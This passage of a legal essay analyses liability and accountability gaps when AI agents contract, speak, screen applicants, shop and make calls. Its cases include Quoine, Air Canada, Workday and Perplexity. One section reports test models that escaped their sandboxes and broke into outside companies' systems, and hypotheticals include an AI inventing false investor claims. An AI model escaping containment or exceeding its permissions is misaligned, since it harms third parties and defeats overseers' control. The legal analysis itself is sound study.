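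Section 14 then allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or of the resulting terms. An electronic agent and a human can also form one. This removes an old objection to automated deals, that a contract needs two parties who agree to something. The drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to read the definition of an electronic agent to cover them. Today's AI agents therefore easily fit that definition, at least for the steps they take without asking.

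The section establishes that a contract can exist but gives little guidance on whose contract it is. The federal E-Sign Act of 2000 has a similar rule, which applies only if the electronic agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound" and so leaves attribution to other law. Under section 10 of the uniform act, an individual who mistakenly orders 1,000 lamps from a shop's software can sometimes undo the order if the software offered no chance to correct it. A customer whose own AI agent mistakenly orders 1,000 lamps would struggle to use that rule because the customer didn't personally make the mistake.

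The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), is a template that binds nobody until a legislature enacts it. It covers computer systems that can act without a human reviewing or intervening in each action. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute such actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform such actions, and an unexpected result does not by itself change this.

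Under the model law, the other side can't rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. If a shop that buys 40 lemons a week orders 40,000 through its agent, the wholesaler should probably check with the shop before filling the order. This is roughly the protection that Chopra and White sought from agency law, but it doesn't require anyone to pretend that the software has authority. However, it depends on what the wholesaler knew, and the wholesaler may be using an AI agent too.

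### Whose knowledge counts?

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what the owners of two computers knew. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that set its own prices. On 19 April 2017, after Quoine had changed some passwords without updating all its systems, the exchange lost contact with outside price data and most offers disappeared. Quoine's software then automatically bought ether for customers who had traded on borrowed funds, at the only prices left, which were B2C2's. B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the going rate, for when the market was nearly empty. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

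Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract if the other side knew of its mistake about a fundamental term. No human on either side knew of the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that because the programs were deterministic, doing only what their programmers had told them to do, the relevant knowledge was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contract was made. The court therefore asked whether Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it. It found that he had not, and held Quoine to the trades by four judges to one.

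Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. A reasonable trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

It is unclear how the majority's test applies to an agent that nobody programmed step by step. Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to buy good equipment cheaply. The agent finds a €2,900 espresso machine on sale for €29, writes in its working notes that the price is surely an error, and orders ten. The model company's engineers have never heard of the café, the agent's builder wrote general instructions about comparing prices, and the owner was asleep. If courts look only at what these people knew, nobody knew of the mistake, even though the agent's notes recorded it.

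If a human buyer had noticed the error, the law would generally treat the café owner as knowing it too, because a principal is taken to know what an agent learns while acting for them. If the software is treated as a tool, the owner gets the contract but isn't taken to know about the error, which is hard to defend. A court could avoid this result by treating the agent's notes as information in the owner's possession, as it might treat an unread letter in the owner's office. Mance's approach would work as well and is simpler, since it doesn't require a court to identify anyone's state of mind behind the purchase. The trial judge in *Quoine* confined his reasoning to programs with no mind of their own, so a later court could choose between these approaches.

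### The chatbot that gave the wrong answer

Companies are also responsible for statements made on their behalf, even without a contract. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, applied for the discount within days, and was refused.

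In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that customers had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another.

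The airline's argument, as the tribunal recorded it, was odd because it would have covered human staff as well as AI, and employers are ordinarily responsible for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal could therefore reject it without a new rule for AI. Many commentators describe the case as one in which an airline blamed its robot, which leaves out that the argument also covered human staff.

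The Air Canada decision binds no other court, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care. Air Canada had not shown that it took such care to keep its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its agent thoroughly could accept that the agent's words were its own and still argue that it had not been careless. If that argument succeeded, the customer would need a claim that doesn't depend on fault, such as breach of contract.

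### A software vendor as the employer's agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, "agent" has its legal meaning and refers to a software company. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday in California in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

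Workday was not hiring anyone itself, and US discrimination law mostly regulates employers, but the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday could fall within that definition because employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which they traditionally do themselves. She distinguished this from software that merely applies an employer's criteria by rote, such as a spreadsheet that filters a list. She wrote that drawing a line between human and software decision-makers could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

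She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, so they do not require proof of intent.

Two later rulings made the case much bigger. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, open to applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's tools had screened since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 she added applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, which Workday had bought. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated, and the case does not appear to have reached trial by early December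 2026.

If the retailer and the vendor in the recruiting example were American, the case against the vendor would be stronger than the one against Workday. The vendor's agent wrote the screening criteria itself and rejected 370 people without showing them to the manager, which is far more than a spreadsheet does. The retailer would still be liable as the employer, so the applicants could sue both companies. The vendor's liability is less clear if it only sold the software and the retailer ran it on its own computers. One could then argue that the retailer delegated nothing to the vendor and did its own hiring with a tool it had bought.

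The model company is a less likely defendant, because nobody delegated hiring to it. The background-check firm's position depends on what it returned, as under the *SCHUFA* ruling. If it recommended rejecting someone, it arguably took over part of the employer's function.

Vendors can fairly object that this theory makes them answerable for jobs they don't offer and workplaces they have never seen. But a vendor can compare outcomes across all its customers, so it is much better placed than any single employer to notice that its product rejects older applicants. The theory also avoids the question of whether the software is a person, because the vendor is the delegate.

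### Who enters the shop?

A shopping agent works on other companies' websites, where its user's permission may not be enough. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from 1986, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses certain computers without authorisation, and lets companies sue over some losses. The word "whoever" sets the status condition, and "accesses" sets the function condition.

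Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with a built-in AI assistant that can shop for its user. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of its site. Amazon alleged that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself, and that Amazon could not tell Comet's activity from a human's. In a letter to Perplexity's chief executive, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store and then changed course. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar Californian statute. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

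On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary ban while the case continues. She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 ruling against a company that kept accessing Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop. She found strong evidence that Perplexity "accesses with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. On this view Perplexity was the one accessing the site, and only Amazon could authorize that access. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the ban on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

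The same court vacated the ban on 4 August. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) says that no earlier ruling had settled the issue. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. They wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused, because Amazon's theory might have exposed ordinary shoppers to prosecution. The claim under Californian law failed for the same reason.

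Calling the assistant a tool can't decide the case by itself, because "whoever" covers companies, and either Perplexity or the customer might have been the one using the tool. How the software connects therefore matters a great deal. According to the opinion's description, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court stressed that the user's browser, not Perplexity, communicates directly with Amazon's servers.

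One could also say that the customer lends Perplexity a browser, since the customer says what to buy but Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. In favor of the court's reading, the customer starts the task, owns the account and pays for the goods. That reading is less persuasive when an agent runs entirely on its maker's servers and keeps the customer's login there, because the maker's computers then contact the shop, much as Power Ventures' did. Companies could redesign their software so that the connection comes from the customer's laptop, although the shop would notice little difference.

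In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks the opinion invites courts to examine what providers do to help their users, and that at some undefined point the provider will become the one who acts. He expects inconsistent rulings and high legal costs. The judges limited their holding to "access" under the CFAA on the record before them, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. The reasoning also applies only if a user asked for the access, and nobody had asked for it when AI models broke into real companies' systems during security tests in 2026.

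The ruling leaves mostly open whether customers, who have Amazon's permission to enter their own accounts, lose that permission by sending an agent that Amazon's terms forbid. *Van Buren* (2021) made it harder to argue that they do, because the US Supreme Court held that someone entitled to obtain information doesn't break the Act by obtaining it for an improper purpose. But the Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service, and Goldman points out that this could leave users exposed to claims Perplexity has escaped.

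Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). That appears to be the latest decision, and the case is back before the district court.

Amazon has since changed its approach. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showed Muse's users a notice that an unauthorised agent breached the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Both moves rest more on contract law than on hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Contract law suits Amazon because the company doesn't have to show who "accessed" anything. But the contract is with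 Amazon's own customers, and a shop is unlikely to want to sue its customers.

### The user as "caller of record"

Companies that sell AI agents also use contracts to decide in advance who counts as having acted. Grok Bot, an agent from SpaceXSI (formerly xAI, the company behind the Grok models), can telephone businesses, wait on hold and negotiate. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user said the agent spent about 25 minutes on the phone with his internet provider, turned down three attempts to sell him extras and saved him nearly $500 a year. The agent asked for his approval before accepting the final terms.

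PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) reported on 9 November that the product's terms make users legally responsible for Grok Bot's calls. Hembree dates the terms to 31 October. Section 2.7 of the *Grok Bot Terms*, published on the website of Cursor, a programming software company, makes the customer "the caller of record and solely responsible" for calls, including compliance with laws on robocalls and recording. The customer may call only people who have agreed to hear from them, and must indemnify the provider (cover its losses) if someone brings a claim over a call.

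Section 2.4 makes the customer responsible for everything else the agent does, whether or not the customer intended, anticipated or authorised it, unless the provider's gross negligence or wilful misconduct directly caused the loss. This is harsher than agency law, under which a principal can sometimes disown an act that went beyond the agent's authority. It resembles the Restatement's treatment of instruments, except that the manufacturer of an ordinary instrument may be liable for a defect, while the provider here tries to exclude that liability as far as the law permits.

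Such clauses determine which of the two parties who accept them bears a cost that either could have borne, and the indemnity lets the provider pass on to the customer what it has to pay others. The clauses may also help third parties somewhat. If an internet supplier wants to hold a customer to a deal that the bot struck, it has useful evidence that the deal was the customer's, because the customer accepted section 2.2, which authorises actions the bot takes by itself within its permissions.

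But a contract can't take away the rights of someone who never agreed to it. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the main US law on robocalls, restricts artificial-voice calls to mobile and residential numbers without the recipient's consent, and allows damages of at least $500 per call. It applies to whoever "makes" the call. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the statute, explained that this depends on who took the steps needed to place the call and who was closely enough involved to count as having initiated it. The Commission treated an app as the maker of the texts it sent to a user's whole address book with little input from the user, but not another app that texted invitations only to contacts its user had selected.

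A court would probably reach the result described in section 2.7 if a customer asked the bot to ring one named dentist. The result could differ if the customer asked for "the cheapest plumber in town" and the bot rang 40 people at home from numbers that belong to its provider. Calling the customer the caller of record wouldn't change how the calls came about. Similarly, naming a controller under the GDPR in a contract doesn't change how the data came to be processed.

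Grok's calling feature has since moved closer to the first case. According to EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users*, published on 4 December 2026, users must approve each call before it starts, can follow a live transcript, and can join in or hang up. These controls do more to make the user the caller than any wording in the terms. The terms also require the bot to announce that it is a virtual assistant calling on the customer's behalf, which is similar to the disclosure the European Commission recommends for agents. The person who answers therefore at least learns that there is a customer behind the call who can be held to the deal.

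According to RedUSERS's *Elon Musk da garantías sobre Grok que SpaceX no considera* (2026), Elon Musk promised in October 2026 that the company would cover the cost if the agent made a mistaken purchase, but he gave no details, and the company's policy made the user responsible. A customer might argue that they relied on the promise, but written terms usually prevail over a vague public remark.

People outside the contract are already ignoring this division of responsibility. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man who had allegedly used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while other claimants were suing xAI on the theory that it was responsible for what Grok makes. xAI's terms may help it recover losses from a user, but they are not in themselves a defence against a victim who never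 accepted them.

Users can have duties under two contracts at once. Section 3 of the Grok Bot terms makes the customer responsible for complying with the terms of any service they connect to the bot. If a shop's terms forbid AI agents, a customer who sends one has broken the shop's contract and can't pass the blame to the agent's provider, though few customers making small purchases will have read either contract.

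The indemnity also protects the provider only if the customer can pay. Suppose the bot wrongly calls 40 plumbers at home and a court finds that the provider made the calls. At the minimum of $500 each, the provider owes $20,000, which it can try to recover from a customer who pays as little as $30 a month for the service. If the court instead finds that the customer made the calls, the plumbers have to collect from the customer, and the provider may owe them nothing, even though it could have capped the number of calls.

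## When does nobody meet the definition?

An accountability gap exists when no person meets the definition of whoever bears the duty. The 40 plumbers whom the bot rang at home are not in one, because they have two possible defendants and a court can choose between them. Commentators often use the phrase more loosely, for almost any case in which an AI system does harm and the victim gets nothing. Far fewer cases meet the strict definition, but better contracts or fuller records won't close the gaps that do.

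The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, uses the related term "liability gap" for cases where no natural or legal person is liable for the harm an AI system causes, or for its other conduct. This is wider than an accountability gap, as one of the paper's examples shows. A household robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can work out why. Its makers had tested it very thoroughly and designed it to avoid people, so they could argue that the injury was unforeseeable. The Law Commission doubts that this would work, because the family need only show that a robot moving around a home might hurt a child, not how it would happen. But the makers might still avoid liability by showing that they took every reasonable precaution.

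The family would then get no compensation, which makes this a liability gap, but it isn't an accountability gap if the makers owed the child a duty of care and met it.

### Three problems that look like gaps

Sometimes a person meets the definition but can't carry out the duties that come with it. A shop that uses a general office agent for recruitment, against its vendor's terms, becomes the provider of a high-risk system that it did not write and can't document. Osmond and Jego warn that laws which misdescribe agents will direct liability towards "entities that do not control the relevant risks". That may be unfair and ineffective, but a regulator can still fine somebody. Legislators can fix the problem by moving the duty, or by giving the person who bears it the access they need.

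In other cases a person meets the definition but nobody can find them. If an agent telephones a householder and won't say who it is calling for, its customer still has all the duties of a caller. Disclosure rules, registers and logs can supply the customer's name.

Several people may also meet the definition and each say that another is responsible, as the Austrian energy supplier and its credit agency did. The Law Commission notes that long supply chains are not new to the law. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case of a snail in a bottle of ginger beer, the courts held that the manufacturer owed a duty to the drinker, even though a retailer had sold the bottle. The Commission finds it less clear what each company behind a medical AI system owes a patient. The hospital can stop using the system but had little say in its design, while the firm that prepared the training data never meets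 a patient but may have shaped the diagnosis.

One way to separate these problems from a true accountability gap is to imagine a judge who has every log, contract and email. If that judge could name a person who bears the duty, there is no gap, however hard the case would be in practice.

### When the law requires a human or an official

The status condition causes some gaps directly. The Australian tax office's letter was not a decision because no official had thought about its contents, and the police in San Bruno had no human driver to ticket.

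A less obvious case comes from vicarious liability, which makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a clerk at a property firm carelessly sends a demolition crew to the wrong address, and the crew knocks down a stranger's garden wall. The stranger has no contract with the firm but can make it pay by proving that the clerk was careless.

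Now suppose an AI agent makes the same booking with the same mistake. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. According to Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement concludes that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a legal person. The stranger would therefore have to show that the firm itself was careless in choosing, setting up or checking the agent. A firm that took reasonable care would still be vicariously liable for the clerk's mistake, but not for the agent's.

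This gap has limits. An employer remains vicariously liable if a human employee misuses an AI tool. Some duties, such as a hospital trust's duty to its patients, can't be handed to anyone else. A customer can rely on a contract. But a passer-by or a neighbour often can't rely on any of these.

Careful drafting can prevent this kind of gap. If the keeper of a driverless car in Germany left its supervision to an AI agent, the car would have no human supervisor, but the keeper would be in breach.

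### When the law requires knowledge that nobody had

Many offences depend on what a person knew or intended. The Law Commission illustrates this with the English offence of knowingly or recklessly making a false statement to induce someone to enter into certain financial agreements. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors without any human checking the messages. The system learns that false claims about the company's products bring in more money, and starts making them.

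The system can't commit the offence. A company usually has a guilty mind only if the law can attribute a relevant person's state of mind to it, but nobody at this company knew about the false claims. The company was reckless only if it was aware of the risk of false statements and took that risk unreasonably. The Law Commission thinks this may be hard to prove if the risk seemed remote.

It may be easier than the paper suggests. The paper says it is well known that AI systems invent things, and it criticizes lawyers who cite cases from a chatbot without checking them. A financial company that sends investors AI-written messages without reading them seems to be in much the same position.

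A stronger example of a gap would be a company that tested its system, read a sample of its messages every week and found nothing wrong for two years. If the system then began to make false statements in messages outside the sample, and people invested because of them, nobody would have had the knowledge or recklessness that the offence requires. The company might still have to compensate the investors under civil law.

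### When an exclusion removes the only candidate

Legislators also create gaps deliberately, by exempting people they don't want to burden. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, and Article 2(10) separately exempts individuals from deployers' obligations in the course of "a purely personal, non-professional activity".

Suppose a man asks his AI assistant to find out who scratched his car. The assistant takes a blurred image from his security camera and sharpens it with an image generator, which produces a clear face that looks like a neighbour who was on holiday when the car was scratched. The assistant then posts the picture on a local social media page and asks whether anyone knows this vandal.

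Article 50(4) of the Act requires a deployer to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Here the public has seen an unlabelled deepfake, but the man isn't a deployer. In its July guidelines, the European Commission expressly treats individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media as outside the Act's scope. Nobody else used the system, so nobody had to add the label, which makes this an accountability gap in the strict sense.

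The exclusion covers only the deployer's duties. The company that provides the image generator must still mark its output in a machine-readable way, and the assistant's provider must design the assistant to tell people they are dealing with an AI. The neighbour can also sue the man for defamation. Posting the picture publicly could also take him outside the GDPR's household exemption and make him a controller, even though he is not a deployer under the AI Act.

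An agent could also turn its owner's private activity into a professional one. The guidelines treat an activity as professional if a person regularly gains an economic benefit from it. Someone who asks an agent to sell a few old bicycles is acting privately, but that may change if the agent finds that the sales are profitable and starts buying more bicycles to resell.

Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. In the guidelines' example, researchers studying whether people can distinguish a talking AI system from a human don't have to tell participants which one they are speaking to. This is another strict gap, but a sensible one, because telling participants would make the experiment impossible and research ethics rules still apply.

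An agent's classification can work like an exclusion. The office agent that drifted into scoring warehouse workers had a deployer, but that deployer had no duties under Article 26 because the agent didn't count as high-risk.

### The models that left their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then said its models had entered the systems of several outside organisations during tests. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, an Associated Press report by Tucker (2026), describes further disclosures by leading technology companies. These incidents involve two kinds of gap, an exclusion and a missing intention.

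Each company was arguably the deployer of the system it was testing, because it chose to run a model with tools and a goal and decided how to run it. But a deployer would have few duties here, because most of them apply only to high-risk systems, and breaking into computers is not a use listed in Annex III.

The provider's role matters more. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, explains that the Act requires companies that build the most powerful models to evaluate and limit the dangers. But a company becomes a model's provider only by placing it on the market. The company was therefore the provider of the model in a test if that model was already on sale in the EU, but a model that had never been released did not yet have a provider.

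Article 2(8) is a second obstacle because it excludes research, testing and development done before a system or model is put on the market or into service. Article 2(6) is a weaker defence because it only covers models developed solely for research, and a model that a company means to sell doesn't qualify.

It is uncertain whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers a test from which the model escapes. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and another company's servers are clearly real-world conditions. However, the Act defines such testing as something done outside a laboratory or simulation in order to gather data and check that the system complies. A company that believed its test was sealed was not trying to do that, so on a literal reading the accident stays within the exclusion. But the exclusion's apparent purpose is to leave companies alone while their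 work affects nobody else, and on that reading it should end when the model reaches someone else's computer.

The Commission can also argue from Article 55, which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the models' development as well as from their sale and use. A company that already sells such a model in the EU would find it difficult to argue that the Commission has no authority over its development. But the gap remains for a company that tests a dangerous model without having released one in the EU.

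The Commission has not yet taken a position. The companies first handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the office later asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

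On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission was assessing both companies' replies. Formal proceedings might open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. People familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such cases.

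### Did anyone intend to break in?

If an agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held of Perplexity's shopping assistant, then the party that accessed the other computers is most obviously the company running the test. But the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional access. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026), OpenAI says it neither instructed nor foresaw what its models did, and learned of the incident only after Hugging Face disclosed it.

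Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* concludes that no human at OpenAI had the intention the US statute requires. Legal experts whom Tucker consulted said prosecutors would face an extremely high burden because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks. If nobody had the required intention, there is a gap in the criminal law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the statute would probably prohibit the reported acts if a human had performed them. It also points to a possible gap in British law, where the computer misuse statute dates from 1990, and raises the question of when negligently or recklessly releasing a harmful system should be an offence.

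A nonprofit is trying to overcome this problem in a California lawsuit. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes such access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also relies on a California statute in force since January. That statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

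The new statute may help claimants less than it seems to, because it removes a defence but still leaves them to prove every part of the claim, including knowledge. OpenAI could accept full responsibility for its models' behaviour and still say that it knew nothing about the access. The statute also refers to harm to the plaintiff, and the models entered another company's systems, not the nonprofit's.

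Negligence looks more promising because it doesn't require anyone to have intended the break-in. Mondaq points to OpenAI's deliberate choice to run models with offensive capabilities in an environment that failed to contain them. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer quoted by Tucker, compares this to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked, though he hesitates to call the models tigers. Companies may reply that the particular escape route was too novel to foresee. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects AI developers to raise this defence in American courts. The defence was more plausible for the first incident than it would be for one now.

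The duty to report stolen personal data had no such gap. HSF Kramer points out that the definition of a data breach under UK and EU law doesn't require a human attacker. The duty falls on whoever held the data as a controller.

### When nobody performs the function

The last kind of gap has no exclusion and no missing state of mind. There is simply nobody doing what the definition describes.

Suppose a self-employed piano teacher uses an agent to book lessons, keep notes on pupils and send invoices. She pays the vendor two years in advance and then dies. The agent keeps accepting new pupils, recording their parents' telephone numbers and sending reminders about lessons that won't take place. When a mother asks it to delete her son's details, it replies politely, but no person sees her request.

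The teacher was the deployer and the controller while she was alive, but a dead person can be neither. Her executor takes over her property, and becomes responsible for the agent after finding it and deciding to leave it running. Before then, one can hardly say that the executor is using the agent or has determined why it processes anyone's data. The vendor is still the agent's provider, but it was a processor acting for a controller who no longer exists.

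A regulator might argue that the vendor becomes the controller by continuing to host the agent after the customer's death. That argument is convincing once somebody tells the vendor about the death, since the vendor can then choose whether to switch the agent off. It is much weaker while the vendor sees only a paid account and no complaints. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, but nobody seems to meet the definition between the death and the time the vendor learns of it.

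An AI agent can be left without a deployer when the company that deployed it dissolves. In England, a dissolved company's remaining property generally passes to the Crown, which can disclaim it, but it would be implausible to say that the Crown is using the company's AI sales agent. An employee's departure doesn't have the same effect, because the company remains the deployer of whatever the employee set up.

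Most abandoned agents will stop when the money runs out, so the periods when nobody meets the definition should be short. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own computing could continue much longer, and its host might then be the only company able to stop it.

Another such gap arises when a recruiting agent finds an outside service by itself. If regulators treat the agent and the service as one system, nobody has the duty to assess it before release, because nobody developed the combination or put it on the market.

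### Is there a responsibility gap in ethics?

Philosophers debated this question long before AI agents were sold. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias began from the premise that people are responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so in principle neither its maker nor its operator can predict it. Matthias concluded that they can't fairly be held responsible for that behaviour, and that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

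Daniel Tigard (2021) rejects this in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible set of practices that people can extend to new technology. On this view, someone can still be to blame, or have a duty to put things right, even if nobody could predict exactly what the machine would do.

Matthias's conclusion is too strong when applied to the law, which often makes people pay for things they couldn't control. A vehicle's keeper in Germany is strictly liable for most accidents, and an employer pays for a clerk's mistake. His argument works better for serious crimes, because most legal systems are rightly reluctant to punish a person who didn't know about or intend any wrongdoing. Tigard's reply doesn't close the legal gaps, because courts can't stretch a statutory definition as freely as people can stretch their ideas about blame.

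### The case that somebody is always there

Sceptics reply that almost every agent has a company behind it. An agent needs a computer, an account and a goal, and somebody supplied each of them. Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the UK statement, told the Law Gazette that "in the real world there's a user, someone who has decided to deploy AI". In his view, the choice to use the system, or sometimes not to use it, causes the harm in most real examples.

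That user can still be liable in negligence, because a court asks only who owed the victim a duty of care and breached it, not who was the deployer or controller. According to Whittaker, who was in the expert group that supported the drafters, the statement finds that a careless user and the developer of a narrow-purpose application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The maker of a general-purpose model usually won't be liable for uses it could not foresee. Developers and deployers are also likely to be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless that harm was unforeseeable.

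Product liability can apply even when nobody is at fault. In Britain it covers an AI system built into a physical product such as a robot, but probably not pure software. The Law Commission plans to review this.

Lavy calls the AI liability gap more theoretical than real, relying on cases in which courts dealt with uncertain causes. For example, workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, often couldn't prove which of several employers had exposed them to the fibres responsible. English judges held an employer liable if the worker showed that it had materially increased the risk.

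Most of this is convincing as an account of compensation. Someone injured by an agent will usually find a company to sue, and a defendant who blames the software is unlikely to persuade a court. But Lavy concedes that harm can occur even when the decision to use AI was reasonable, and that causation may be difficult to prove. According to the statement, nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system, so the property firm can avoid vicarious liability by replacing its clerk with one.

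The statement also covers much less than the sceptics' argument requires. It deals with private law and unintentional harm. It leaves out data protection, public authorities' use of AI and the formation of contracts by AI, where much depends on terms such as "controller" and "decision-maker". It therefore can't show that somebody always meets the definitions of those terms. The statement doesn't bind any court, but Laura Gallagher of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects it to be highly influential.

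Ordinary law often leaves a victim with a claim but doesn't replace the missing duty:

| Gap | What other law may offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes a clerk's mistake | A negligence claim against the firm | Liability without the firm's own fault |
| False messages to investors | A civil claim against the company | A criminal conviction |
| A private person's unlabelled deepfake | Defamation and data protection claims | The label |
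| A model escapes its test | A negligence claim against the developer | A conviction, and perhaps a duty to assess the risk beforehand |
| An agent outlives its owner | A possible claim against the owner's estate | Someone to supervise the agent and answer requests |

The Law Commission agrees with the sceptics on several points. It says in its paper that autonomy makes liability gaps possible, not certain, and that such gaps are neither unique to AI nor necessarily a problem. Plenty of harm between humans leads to no liability, and most bad behaviour is not a crime. Whether a gap matters depends on whether it defeats the purpose of the rule. Michael Workman, lead lawyer on the Law Commission's paper, also appears in the expert group listed on the page for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*.

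Some gaps can be left open without defeating the law's purpose. Few people would want regulators to pursue a grandmother over an unlabelled Christmas card, and the neighbour in the car example has better remedies than a label. A duty on hosting companies could probably fix the nuisance caused by the piano teacher's agent.

The gap in vicarious liability deserves more concern because a business can create it by using software instead of staff. The firm would then do the same work and make the same mistakes, but strangers would bear more of the losses. The gap for escaped tests is also serious, because a negligence claim comes only after the damage, while the AI Act's duties are meant to make companies look for the danger beforehand.

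## Should the law reword its roles or place duties on the AI agent itself?

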